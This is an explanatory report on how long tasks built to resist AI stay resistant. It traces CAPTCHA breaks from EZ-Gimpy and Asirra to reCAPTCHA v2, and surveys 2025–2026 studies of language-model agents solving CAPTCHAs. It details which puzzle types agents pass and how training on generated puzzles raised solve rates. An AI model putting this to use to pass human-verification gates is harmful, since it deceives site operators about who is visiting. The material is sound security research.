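# How long tasks designed to resist AI stay resistant

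## What makes a task resistant to AI, and when has it stopped being so?

Since at least the 1990s, people have built tasks that humans can do and computers cannot. Websites use them to keep out automated programs, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use them to measure progress. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves a player needs to keep distinguishing humans from machines. By 3 September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one run the model used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

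A resistant task is designed so that humans succeed at it and the AI systems of its day fail. The human–machine gap is the difference between their success rates on the same task under the same conditions. If people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and a program solves it 10% of the time, the gap is 80 percentage points. The success rates themselves are open to argument. For ARC-AGI-2, the version of the test before ARC-AGI-3, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each task and that at least two of them solved it. Each task is therefore solvable by some people, but this doesn't show that any one person can solve them all. ARC Prize likewise states that humans can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. Yet OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester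 scored 48% on a scale that also counts moves.

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on very large amounts of it, and can therefore answer questions or write code. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a step, reading the result and choosing the next. A harness is the software that gives a model its memory, its tools and the format for its actions during a test.

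Scores also depend a good deal on the harness. The official one for ARC-AGI-3 threw away the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves. Astra's 99.9% also came from a harness that preserves reasoning, and it scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard one. Human players remember their own plans, so a model that loses its plans is arguably not playing under the same conditions. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the scores, makes roughly this argument. ARC Prize defends the plainer harness because it treats every company's model alike, but now reports both scores.

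### Difficulty, controlled conditions and possession

A machine may fail a test because it cannot do the task. CAPTCHAs, the distorted words and picture puzzles on sign-up pages, originally relied on this kind of difficulty. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues defined one as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass and current computer programs cannot. They argued that nobody can prove such a test will hold against future programs, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes it. A designer can only offer evidence that another such program is hard to write. Their evidence was that AI researchers agreed the underlying problem was hard, though they conceded that many of those researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually.

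The difficulty also has to be lopsided. The engineer Omar Syed invented the board game Arimaa in 2002 to be hard for computers, and a player has about 17,000 legal moves on an average turn. But a flood of options troubles people too, as Wu, in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, points out. What favoured the human was that pieces move one square at a time, so the board changes slowly and a person can plan ahead. (Wu's program won the Arimaa prize challenge in 2015 all the same.)

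Controlled conditions make a task resistant by keeping out machines that could do it. Pocket calculators have done long division for decades, but a school can still test long division by collecting the calculators at the door. Better AI does not directly weaken this kind of resistance, though smaller and better hidden devices do. Secrecy is a milder version, in which the maker of a test withholds the questions so that nobody can prepare a program for them. Von Ahn and colleagues refused to count secrecy as resistance. They imagined a test that draws its paragraphs from a large secret book, and observed that anyone who got hold of the book could pass without advancing AI.

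A third way to keep a machine out is to require something a person has and the machine lacks, such as a body, a document or a cryptographic key. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose digital credentials that show a website that their holder is a real person without revealing which one. The scheme relies on their claim that AI can neither pass as a person offline nor break advanced cryptography. The cryptography is meant to be too hard for AI to break, but it does not rely on a gap between human and machine ability, since people cannot break it either. People get through because an issuer gave them a credential.

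That makes possession more robust to progress in AI but more vulnerable to ordinary human behaviour. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for logging in to its services, distinguish "something you have" from "something you are". They accept a fingerprint or a face only together with a physical device, because biometric features are not secrets and anyone can photograph a face. They also state that their protections are meant to stop theft of credentials, and that there are very few technical means of stopping a holder from sharing them willingly. A valid key therefore shows that the key was present, but not that its owner was using it.

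Five families of resistant task have a long enough history to study, and they lean on these supports unequally.

- **CAPTCHAs** started out on difficulty alone and have been moving away from it. Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* describes newer services that show no puzzle and look instead at whether the visit comes from a genuine device, at the history of its network address and at its cookies. That is closer to possession.
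- **Games** rest on difficulty.
- **Benchmarks**, the standard sets of problems on which researchers compare AI systems, rest on difficulty too, usually with some secrecy about the questions.
- **Exams** rest on controlled conditions. For a long time the difficulty of the questions helped as well, and a take-home essay had little else to protect it.
- **Proof of personhood**, meaning any way to show that an account belongs to a real and unique human, rests on possession, often with a check in person when someone first enrols.

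### First break, parity and retirement

A task's lifespan runs from its publication or deployment to one of three dates, and it means little unless the end date is specified. The first break is the date a program first clearly exceeds the success rate that the task's designers said machines could reach. Parity is the date a program matches the human reference score under the task's own rules. Retirement is the date the people relying on the task replace it or stop trusting it.

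Suppose a company launches a picture puzzle in January 2030. It states that no program should solve more than 1% of the pictures, and people solved 90% in its own trials. In September 2030, a student writes a program that solves 6%, which is the first break. In January 2033, a better program solves 90%, which is parity. But thousands of websites use the puzzle on their sign-up pages, their owners see no rush of fake accounts, and the company doesn't withdraw it until January 2037. It is correct to say that the puzzle lasted eight months (until the first break), three years (until parity) or seven years (until withdrawal).

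The events can also come in a different order. A nervous company might have withdrawn the puzzle in October 2030, and then nobody would have tried to get a program to 90%. ARC-AGI-3 shows the opposite case. Willison puts its release in March 2026, and Buntz (2026) reported Astra's result on 3 September in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Parity by the test's own measure of efficiency therefore took about six months, but ARC Prize still calls the test useful for research and has not retired it. For a task that no program has yet beaten, we know only a minimum lifespan, which complicates prediction.

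The first break is the hardest of these dates to fix, because it depends on a chosen threshold. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, wanted automatic scripts to succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries, or 0.01%. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, thought that too ambitious, since random guesses sometimes succeed, and counted a scheme as broken at 1%, a threshold 100 times higher. If a puzzle's answer is always one of 500 common words, blind guessing solves it 0.2% of the time, which breaks it on the day it appears under the 0.01% rule but not under the 1% rule.

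### Accuracy, attempts and cost

The threshold is as strict as 0.01% because a program can try many times. A program that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try gets through at least once in *n* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% accuracy, it has a 5% chance of getting through in five tries and a 63% chance in a hundred, and it is practically certain to get through in a thousand. Chellapilla and colleagues therefore warn that a puzzle which humans pass 90% of the time and machines 1% of the time may not be good enough when failure has almost no consequence for the machine.

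Limiting attempts lowers an attacker's chance of success without making the task harder. NIST caps consecutive failed logins at 100 for most methods, and gives the six-digit code as its example. A hundred guesses among a million possible codes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a lower cap would lock out more honest people who mistype. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues found in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that many forums similarly blocked a network address after five to seven failed CAPTCHAs. This kind of block works only while attackers can't easily switch to another address.

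A designer can also require everyone to take the test several times. Von Ahn and colleagues proved that repetition can widen any gap between human and program success rates to as close to 100 points as the designer wants. If the human from above, who succeeds 90% of the time, and the program, which succeeds 10% of the time, must each get at least four out of five answers right, the human passes about 92% of the time and the program about 0.05%. But the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the original gap, so a gap of 8 points needs about a hundred times as many rounds as a gap of 80. Few people would complete that many to open an email account, so in practice a CAPTCHA can become useless well before programs match humans.

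Resistance also depends on money. Motoyama and colleagues treat a CAPTCHA as a cost to attackers, to be weighed against the value of what it protects. They supposed that a program able to solve a new type of CAPTCHA 30% of the time would cost $10,000 to write, and compared it with hired workers at 50 cents per thousand solutions. The program would have to make more than 65 million attempts before it became cheaper, and websites tended to change their puzzles long before that. So attackers mostly paid people, and spam got through even though no machine had broken the puzzle. Those 2010 labour prices have no bearing on today's models, but attackers still make the same comparison.

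Cost matters far less for a benchmark than for a gate, because a benchmark tests whether any machine can do the task at all, while a gate has to stop machines that are cheap enough to use in bulk. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 showed that a machine could do the task, even though it cost about $19,000, far more than a spammer would pay to register an account.

### Doing a task and checking it

All the tasks so far ask someone to do something. Checking whether somebody else has done it well is a separate ability, and it can be easier or harder than doing the task. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives several examples. A sudoku takes long to solve and moments to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to verify as to do. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and anyone can propose a diet in one sentence that would need years of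 study to confirm.

Wei draws a prediction from this, which he calls the verifier's law: the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This kind of training lets a model try many times and rewards the tries that succeed, so it needs a fast and reliable way to check success. If he is right, the features that make a task convenient as a test also make it easier to train AI to do it. A CAPTCHA has to be gradable by a program, and a popular benchmark nearly always has an answer key.

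His evidence is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to check and that AI has solved them. This is suggestive, but as he partly notes, a benchmark that was hard to check would have had trouble becoming popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks, and we can't learn much from it about how long they last. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that these tasks also differ from one another. An expensive trial would eventually settle the question about the diet, but it is not clear what would settle the merits of a poem.

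Human oversight of AI can depend on either ability. Some oversight relies on an approval or signature that only a person is supposed to be able to give, and it fails when a machine can supply one. Other oversight relies on a person reading a machine's output and catching the mistakes. The reviewer does not have to be better than the machine at the work, since someone who could never have solved the sudoku can still see that a row contains two sevens. When the work is more like the essay, though, even a competent writer may lack the time to find the false sentence.

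## How long did each kind of CAPTCHA last?

In November 1999 the news site Slashdot asked readers to vote for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn and colleagues use this poll to explain why a website might want proof that a visitor is human. The search engine AltaVista already had a test, which asked people to read slightly distorted characters before they registered a web page. Yahoo soon adopted a similar puzzle to stop programs from opening thousands of email accounts a minute.

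Researchers broke each of the individual designs below within about two years, but websites kept using most of them for much longer.

| Kind of CAPTCHA | In public view from | First break | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy, Yahoo's distorted words | about 2000 | November 2002 | August 2004 |
| Yahoo's second text puzzle | August 2004 | late 2004 | unknown |
| Asirra, photos of cats and dogs | March 2007 | March 2008 | after April 2012 |
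| reCAPTCHA v2, picture grids | December 2014 | 2016 | still in use in 2024 |
| Distorted text of all kinds | about 1998 | November 2002 | between 2014 and 2018 |

Only Asirra's designers gave a figure for how well machines could do. For the other rows, the first break is the earliest well-documented attack that solved more than 1% of puzzles. CAPTCHAs stayed in use after they were broken partly because human solvers were cheap, so spammers had little reason to copy a laboratory attack.

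### A definition borrowed from cryptography

The CAPTCHA definition that von Ahn and colleagues published in 2003 uses three numbers, two of which describe how well people do. A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of people pass it with a probability greater than β. If α is 0.95 and β is 0.9, then at least 95% of people must each pass more than nine times out of ten. This can only be checked by trying the test on people, and the results vary with their language and eyesight.

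The third number, η, is a pass rate for programs. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if any program that passes with a probability above η could be used to solve a hard AI problem. "Hard" means that no current program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree it would be difficult to write one. A program could therefore pass the test, but writing it would be an advance in AI. Cryptographers argue the same way when they show that anyone who could break a certain cipher could also factor very large numbers.

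Breaking a CAPTCHA guarantees more progress on the underlying AI problem for some puzzles than for others. For the kind Yahoo used, where the visitor names the word in a distorted picture, passing the test is the same as solving the AI problem. Von Ahn and colleagues also designed a test called MATCHA, which shows two pictures and asks whether one is a distorted copy of the other. They proved that a program that passes MATCHA with probability η can be turned into one that identifies the original of a distorted picture, out of a collection of N, with probability at least η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)). With 1,000 pictures, a 99.9% pass rate guarantees success a third of the time, but a 90% pass rate guarantees it only 0.4% of the time. A program could therefore make MATCHA useless for a website without solving much of the underlying problem.

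They called this a win-win because either the CAPTCHA holds and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They contrasted this with factoring, where a fast method would mainly help people break codes. They also hoped that security researchers, and even spammers, would end up advancing AI. However, the second outcome benefits AI research and doesn't help the website whose CAPTCHA was broken.

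They also acknowledged that AI problems have no security parameter, which is cryptographers' term for a setting that can be raised to make a problem harder. If an attacker learns to factor 1,024-bit numbers, a cryptographer can switch to 2,048-bit numbers, which are far harder to factor. No one knows how to make reading distorted words twice as hard for every future program while keeping it easy for people.

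As substitutes, they proposed repeating the test or switching to a different AI problem. Switching is practical because a CAPTCHA only has to hold while the visitor is answering. A program written a year later can't open accounts in the past, whereas an encrypted letter may have to stay secret for decades. But a computer must be able to produce endless examples of the new problem with their answers, and few hard AI problems allow that.

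### Distorted text

EZ-Gimpy showed a single warped English word against a cluttered background. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) described a program that read the word correctly in 176 of 191 images (92%). The press had reported this work by November 2002, about two years after the first CAPTCHAs. Gimpy, a harder version, showed ten overlapping words and required the visitor to name three. The program passed it 33% of the time, about the rate expected if it read each word with 70% accuracy (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Mori and Malik pointed out that even 33% is enough for a program that can try thousands of times.

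This case best supports the win-win argument. Mori and Malik used a general shape-matching method, which they also applied to handwritten digits and to finding people in photographs. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed it as real progress.

Yahoo replaced EZ-Gimpy in August 2004. The new puzzle used random letters and digits instead of dictionary words, and added lines and arcs as clutter. That year, Chellapilla and Simard attacked it and five other text puzzles in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*. ("Human interaction proof" is another name for a CAPTCHA.) They labelled 2,500 examples of each puzzle by hand. For each puzzle, they wrote custom code to find the characters (segmentation) and trained a neural network to recognise them.

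| Puzzle | Letters found correctly | Each letter recognised | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.9% |

The last column is the chance of finding all the letters multiplied by the chance of then recognising them all. For Google's puzzle, which has 6.5 letters on average, that is 0.102 × 0.893^6.5, or 4.9%. Yahoo's replacement was easier for this program than EZ-Gimpy had been. Even the two lowest scores are nearly 500 times the 0.01% that Chellapilla and Simard thought a good puzzle should allow. EZ-Gimpy had never met that standard, because it drew on only about 600 words.

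The table also shows that the difficulty lay in finding the letters. Recognition stayed above 80% for every CAPTCHA, while success at finding the letters ranged from 95% down to 10%. Google's letters touched each other and followed a curved line, and Ticketmaster drew lines across its letters. A program that can't tell where one letter stops must consider many combinations of shapes that might be letters. If an image contains 20 candidate shapes, of which 8 are real letters, the chance of picking the right 8 at random is 1 in 125,970. Chellapilla and Simard therefore designed puzzles full of stray arcs that could be mistaken for pieces of letters, and Microsoft used a similar version on its Hotmail sign-up page.

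*Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, a 2005 follow-up by Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, compared people and machines on the recognition step alone. It tested 44 employees of a large software company and a neural network on single distorted letters and digits. The network did as well as the people or better in all seven experiments, and its lead was largest where the distortion was worst. On characters with heavily rippled outlines, people did poorly while the network stayed above 99.5% accuracy. The network had an advantage because it trained on 90,000 characters in each experiment and the people had no such practice. A real attacker could have the same advantage, though, since a website can't train its visitors.

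Warping the letters more would now shut out people before it shut out programs. Humans were still better only at segmentation, and that advantage eroded as well. By 2011, automated attacks worked against 13 of 15 text puzzles on popular websites. Google's reCAPTCHA had even shown people words from scanned books that text-reading software had failed to make out. In December 2014, Google's announcement *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) reported that AI could solve the hardest kind of distorted text with 99.8% accuracy, and that such text was "no longer a dependable test" on its own. The figure came from Google's own research, so it reflects what a leading laboratory could do at the time, not what spammers were doing. Google shut its text service down in March 2018, more than 15 years after the first break.

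### Asirra's cats and dogs

Microsoft had tried photographs several years earlier with Asirra, which showed visitors twelve pictures of cats and dogs and asked them to select all the cats. Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) reported in *Asirra* that people solved it 99.6% of the time, in less than half a minute. They expected a computer to have at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of solving it unless machine vision improved dramatically.

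The pictures came from Petfinder, a website that finds homes for animals. Volunteers at shelters had sorted about three million photos into cats and dogs and were adding nearly 10,000 a day. In return, Asirra put an "adopt me" link under each picture. The arrangement gave Microsoft a steady supply of puzzles with known answers, but Asirra's security depended on keeping the labelled photos private. Asirra therefore didn't meet the strict 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, which doesn't let a test rely on a secret database.

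A visitor who guesses at random gets all twelve pictures right once in 4,096 (2^12) tries. According to a contest page that Hugging Face reproduces, computer-vision experts said in an informal poll that better than 60% accuracy per picture would be difficult without a major advance. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) with 60% accuracy gets all twelve right about 0.2% of the time (0.6^12, or 1 in 459).

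The remaining factor of more than 100 most likely comes from two scoring rules. Microsoft's *Human performance in human interactive proofs using partial credit* describes the one that helped people. A visitor who got eleven of the twelve pictures right earned partial credit, and passed if the next attempt was at least as good. In Microsoft's trials, this cut the share of people rejected after two rounds from 2.8% to 0.4%. It barely helped a random guesser, whose chance per round rose from 1 in 4,096 to 1 in 3,957. By the same formula, a classifier that gets 60% of pictures right has a 1 in 404 chance.

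The rule against programs was a "token bucket". Elson, Howell and Douceur (2009) describe it with example numbers in *Counteracting random guess attacks against human interactive proofs with token buckets*. Each network address starts with 100 tokens. Every answer uses one token, and every right answer adds five. Once the tokens run out, the next right answer counts as wrong but still adds tokens, so the visitor has to be right twice within five tries. They put a random guesser's chance of passing at about 5 / 4,096², or 1 in 3.4 million. If the limit is three tries and the chance per round is 1 in 404, the same arithmetic gives 3 / 404², or 1 in 54,000. The limit of three is a guess, but the result matches the designers' figure, which suggests that their figure was for a 60% classifier facing both rules at once.

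Golle submitted *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (2008) to a cryptography archive on 24 March 2008, a year after The Spokesman-Review described Asirra. He had trained a classifier on the colours and textures of the photos. It told cats from dogs with 82.7% accuracy, so it got all twelve pictures right 10.3% of the time (roughly 0.827^12).

Golle's 10.3% is about 50 times the designers' estimate of 0.2%. Both figures are for the bare puzzle without the token bucket. Comparing 10.3% with the designers' 1 in 54,000, which includes the token bucket, would wrongly suggest an error of more than 5,000 times. Nearly all of the actual error came from trusting the poll. Accuracy per picture was 23 points higher than the experts had thought feasible, and raising accuracy to the twelfth power magnified the difference.

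The attack also changed the value of the two rules, partial credit and the token bucket. A classifier that is right 83% of the time often gets exactly eleven pictures right, so partial credit now helped programs as well as people. By Microsoft's formula, Golle's program would pass about one round in six or seven with partial credit, compared with one in ten without it. Golle advised against using partial credit, but thought the token bucket could still make Asirra safe to deploy. At a 10.3% pass rate, a program regains only about half a token for each one it uses, so it eventually runs out. It would stop running out once it passed one round in five, which takes about 87.5% accuracy per picture, only five points more than Golle already had.

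Asirra stayed in service for at least four years after its first break. Bott (2012), in *finally a captcha that works for humans*, was still recommending it in April 2012, and complained that he often had to refresh a text CAPTCHA three or four times before he could read one. In October 2013, BigDATAwire (2013) reported that the data-science site Kaggle was running a contest to classify the same photos, and judged that Golle's 82.7% was already enough to make the test obsolete. Microsoft eventually withdrew Asirra. An undated discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers plan their work, calls it "now defunct".

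### Could repetition have saved it?

Repeating the test was the nearest thing to a security parameter that von Ahn and colleagues had, and they worked out what it costs. Suppose a person passes one round with probability β and a program with probability η. The website runs m rounds and admits anyone who passes enough of them. If it wants to admit people with a probability of at least 1 − ε and programs with a probability of at most ε, the number of rounds it needs is

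m = O( ln(1/ε) / (β − η)² ).

The O means "at most some constant times". The formula follows from setting the pass mark halfway between β and η. A person then fails only if their average over m rounds falls short of β by at least (β − η)/2, and a program passes only if its average exceeds η by at least as much. Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most e^(−2mt²) that the average of m independent rounds misses its expected value by t or more in a given direction. Setting t to (β − η)/2 makes the probability of each error at most e^(−m(β − η)²/2), and this bound drops to ε when m reaches 2 ln(1/ε) / (β − η)².

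Suppose a later classifier classifies 98.9% of Asirra's photos correctly. It passes a round of twelve photos with a probability of 0.989^12, or 87.6%. If people pass 99.6% of rounds, the gap is 12 percentage points, and the formula gives about 540 rounds for an error rate of 2%. The formula overestimates the number of rounds needed when both pass rates are close to 100%, and an exact calculation shows that 50 are enough. A website that allows one failure in 50 rounds admits about 98% of people and 1% of programs. However, at up to 30 seconds a round, a visitor may need 25 minutes to get in.

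Even this is probably too favorable to Asirra, because 99.6% matches the share of people who passed within two rounds with the help of partial credit, and so doesn't seem to be the pass rate for a single round. Without partial credit, 2.8% of people failed twice in a row. If a person's two attempts are independent, people fail about 17% of single rounds (0.167² = 0.028) and pass about 83%.

Repeating the test would still have separated people from Golle's program by a comfortable margin. A rule of four passes in seven rounds would admit about 98% of people and 0.3% of programs, and take at most three and a half minutes. Repetition is useless against a 98.9% classifier, because the program passes more often than people do and each extra round increases its lead. People's attempts may not be independent. If the same few people fail repeatedly, the average pass rate could be as high as 97%,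 but the gap would still be under ten points. Repetition can therefore keep a CAPTCHA useful for a while after it is first broken, but only until programs pass as often as people do.

### What "100%" means for picture grids

In 2014 Google replaced its distorted-text CAPTCHA with reCAPTCHA v2, which let most visitors through after they ticked a box, because software in the background had already judged their behaviour. Visitors whose behaviour was inconclusive had to select the pictures in a grid that matched a clue, such as cats or turkeys. Golle had attacked a very similar task more than six years earlier. By 2016 a program could solve about 71% of the grids.

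Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported that their program solved 100% of CAPTCHAs, against 68 to 71% in earlier work. They counted a session as solved if reCAPTCHA eventually let the program in, however many grids that took, so the program didn't have to get every grid right. It sorted single pictures into 13 categories with 82.4% accuracy, and it skipped any grid that needed an object it had not learned to outline.

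Almost any program can score 100% by this measure, because it can keep trying until it gets in. A program that solves a tenth of the grids will get in after ten grids on average. The earlier 71% was a share of individual grids, so the jump from 71% to 100% overstates the progress between 2016 and 2024. Plesner and colleagues also ran each version of their experiment only 50 to 100 times, so a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of 3 to 6%.

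A better measure is how many grids the program needed compared with a person. The program needed 2.71 on average and the person 3.50, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.11). By the test's own rules that is parity, but only one person was tested, and that person mostly got grids whose pictures change after each tap, while the program mostly got the other types. Browser history also affected the result. The program needed 8.38 grids on average when its browser had no history, and 2.71 when it carried a real user's history. In one early series of runs, reCAPTCHA began treating the program as suspicious after about 20 sessions, and the program was still locked out after nearly 200 grids. By 2024 the service was resisting programs mainly by assessing the visitor, and the pictures contributed little.

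Google had not retired the grids, though. Its newer reCAPTCHA v3 scores visitors' behaviour without showing a puzzle, and websites often show the grids to people whose scores are too low. Researchers were still attacking the service two years later, in *Robot Visions* (2026).

The win-win argument is weaker here than it was for EZ-Gimpy, because Plesner and colleagues broke the CAPTCHA using earlier progress in AI and did not have to solve an open problem. They took a free, general-purpose object-recognition program, which can run on modest hardware, and trained part of it further on about 14,000 labelled pictures. The grids may even have contributed to that earlier progress. Many of them show traffic scenes, and Plesner and colleagues mention the common suspicion that Google used people's answers to help train self-driving cars.

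## Do CAPTCHAs still stop AI agents?

For about two decades, when attackers learned to solve a company's CAPTCHA, the company could respond by changing the puzzle. An attacker's program could read only one style of distorted text or sort one set of photos, so the programmer had to collect new examples whenever the puzzle changed. Attackers can now also use a general-purpose model that reads the instructions on the page and attempts whatever puzzle it finds.

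In August 2025, Teoh, Lin and colleagues presented Halligan, an agent that solves CAPTCHAs, in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*. Halligan ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had no examples of the puzzles or training on them. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges from 26 types of CAPTCHA. Over 30 days, it also solved 70.6% of the unfamiliar puzzles it received from services that sell human CAPTCHA solving. The paper attributes fewer than 4% of the failures on the 2,600 challenges to misread instructions, so new rules alone gave little protection. More than a quarter of the failures were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels out or a count off by one.

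Switching to a new type of puzzle still works against agents that specialize in CAPTCHAs. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built 125 puzzles about three-dimensional space. In one, for example, a visitor might have to drag cars aside until a red one can leave. Two agents trained partly on common CAPTCHAs solved 3.5% and 1.6% of the puzzles, while GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%.

A new puzzle can also help train AI models to solve CAPTCHAs, as Wei's verifier's law predicts. Ding and colleagues used their own puzzle generators to make 55,000 solved examples and trained a small open model on them. The model's success rate on the spatial puzzles rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. On seven conventional puzzle types that were not in its training data, its success rate rose from 56.4% to 73.6%.

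### How often agents get through

Published success rates for leading models run from 28% to 90%, and much of the spread comes from differences in how the studies test them. Roundtable, which sells bot-detection software, tested three models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 in late 2025. Its *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* gives success rates of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% for GPT-5. There were 75 trials, and an agent could attempt several puzzles in each. If each model had 25 trials, Sonnet succeeded in only one more than Gemini. On individual puzzles, Sonnet solved 47% of the fixed grids, 21% of the grids that replace a picture after each click, and none of the grids in which one object spreads over several squares.

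The harness also affects these results. Roundtable's agents worked through Browser Use, a free program that lets a model operate a web browser. They often mistook a replaced picture for an error and tried to undo their clicks. On MirrorCAPTCHA, a 2026 benchmark of 1,000 puzzles in 18 types, every agent that used Browser Use scored zero on six of the types. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that the program can't carry out some of the finer movements. If so, the zeros are weak evidence about the models' own abilities. The same doubt applies to Open CaptchaWorld, a benchmark of 225 puzzles from May 2025, because it also ran its agents through Browser Use. The best agent scored 40.0% on that benchmark, and people scored 93.3%.

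Two later studies cover a wide range of puzzles. In December 2025, *COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 of Open CaptchaWorld's puzzle types. The models looked at the picture and replied in text, and they averaged 42.3% when given the instructions a visitor would see. In June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a simulated web page that they had to operate themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 got 90.0% of the answers right across ten puzzle types, while the weakest model, Qwen-Max, got 9.4%.

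| Study | Date | Puzzles | Best general model | Its score | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open CaptchaWorld | May 2025 | 225, of 20 types | OpenAI o3 | 40.0% | 93.3% |
| Teoh and colleagues | August 2025 | 2,600, of 26 types | GPT-4o | 60.7% | – |
| Roundtable | late 2025 | 75 trials of reCAPTCHA v2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | about 300, of 18 types | GPT-5 | 59.4% | – |
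| Song and colleagues | June 2026 | 10 types | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2026 | 4,000, of 20 types | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.2% | 94.1% |
| Ding and colleagues | November 2026 | 125, in 3 versions each | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 94.1% |

The puzzles differ from row to row, so the scores don't form a trend. Rows with a dash in the human column can't show a gap between humans and machines. The available human scores are probably higher than most users would get. Those in the last two rows come from two annotators and from three of the paper's own authors, who had more patience and practice than most users.

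Only Ding and colleagues tested models released since September 2026. Besides Astra's result, they report 65.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for Gemini 4 Argon, but they did not test the newer GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Zhang and colleagues published in September, but the three commercial models they tested were older: Gemini 3.5 Flash from May 2026, GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025.

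Astra's 74.1% also comes from a medium setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. At the highest setting, on one version of each puzzle, Astra reached 83.2%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 29.6% at its lowest setting to 74.4% at its highest. These tests had no time limit, though, and real CAPTCHAs expire. GPT-5 did badly in Roundtable's trial largely because it reasoned at length, clicked and unclicked the same squares, and ran out of time. In September 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) described a similar case from an Anthropic security report, in which a model asked to pick the odd shape out went over the same images until the test expired. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) identifies the model as one so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it. The case is a single transcript, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

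A website would struggle to use a 20-point gap to tell people from Astra. To admit at least 95% of people and at most 5% of Astra's attempts, it would have to set 33 puzzles and allow up to four mistakes, assuming each puzzle is an independent trial. People took 33.1 seconds per puzzle on average, so the puzzles would add about 18 minutes to signing up.

### Which puzzles held, and why

Five of the 18 CAPTCHA types in *COGNITION* defeated all seven models, which averaged below 20% on each. The visitor had to place a dot at a given spot, pick out an area, click objects in a set order, add up dice, or select every patch of a grid that contains a given object. Rewriting the instructions made little difference. Showing GPT-5 two solved examples raised its score on ordered clicks from 10% to 25% but left it at zero on the other four. There were only about 15 puzzles of each type, so a model that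 scored zero could still have a true success rate of up to roughly 20%.

Wang and colleagues also read GPT-5's written reasoning. The model often described the right place but then gave coordinates just outside the permitted zone. In the counting puzzles, it recognised the individual dice but lost track of them or added them up wrong. In the ordered puzzles, it could identify each object but still assign it to the wrong position.

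A single mistake also greatly reduces the chance of passing these puzzles, as it did with Asirra's twelve photos. On a grid of 16 patches, a person who judges each patch correctly 98% of the time gets the whole grid right 72% of the time (0.98^16), while a program with 90% accuracy per patch does so only 19% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues used the same five puzzle types nine months later, with new pictures and 200 puzzles per type. Their results show which types were still hard.

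| Puzzle | Best general model | Small model trained on CAPTCHAs | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a dot | 88.5% | 20.1% | 100.0% |
| Click in order | 81.5% | 90.1% | 97.5% |
| Pick an area | 37.5% | 60.6% | 97.5% |
| Add up dice | 22.5% | 7.3% | 83.0% |
| Select patches | 12.5% | 10.4% | 73.5% |

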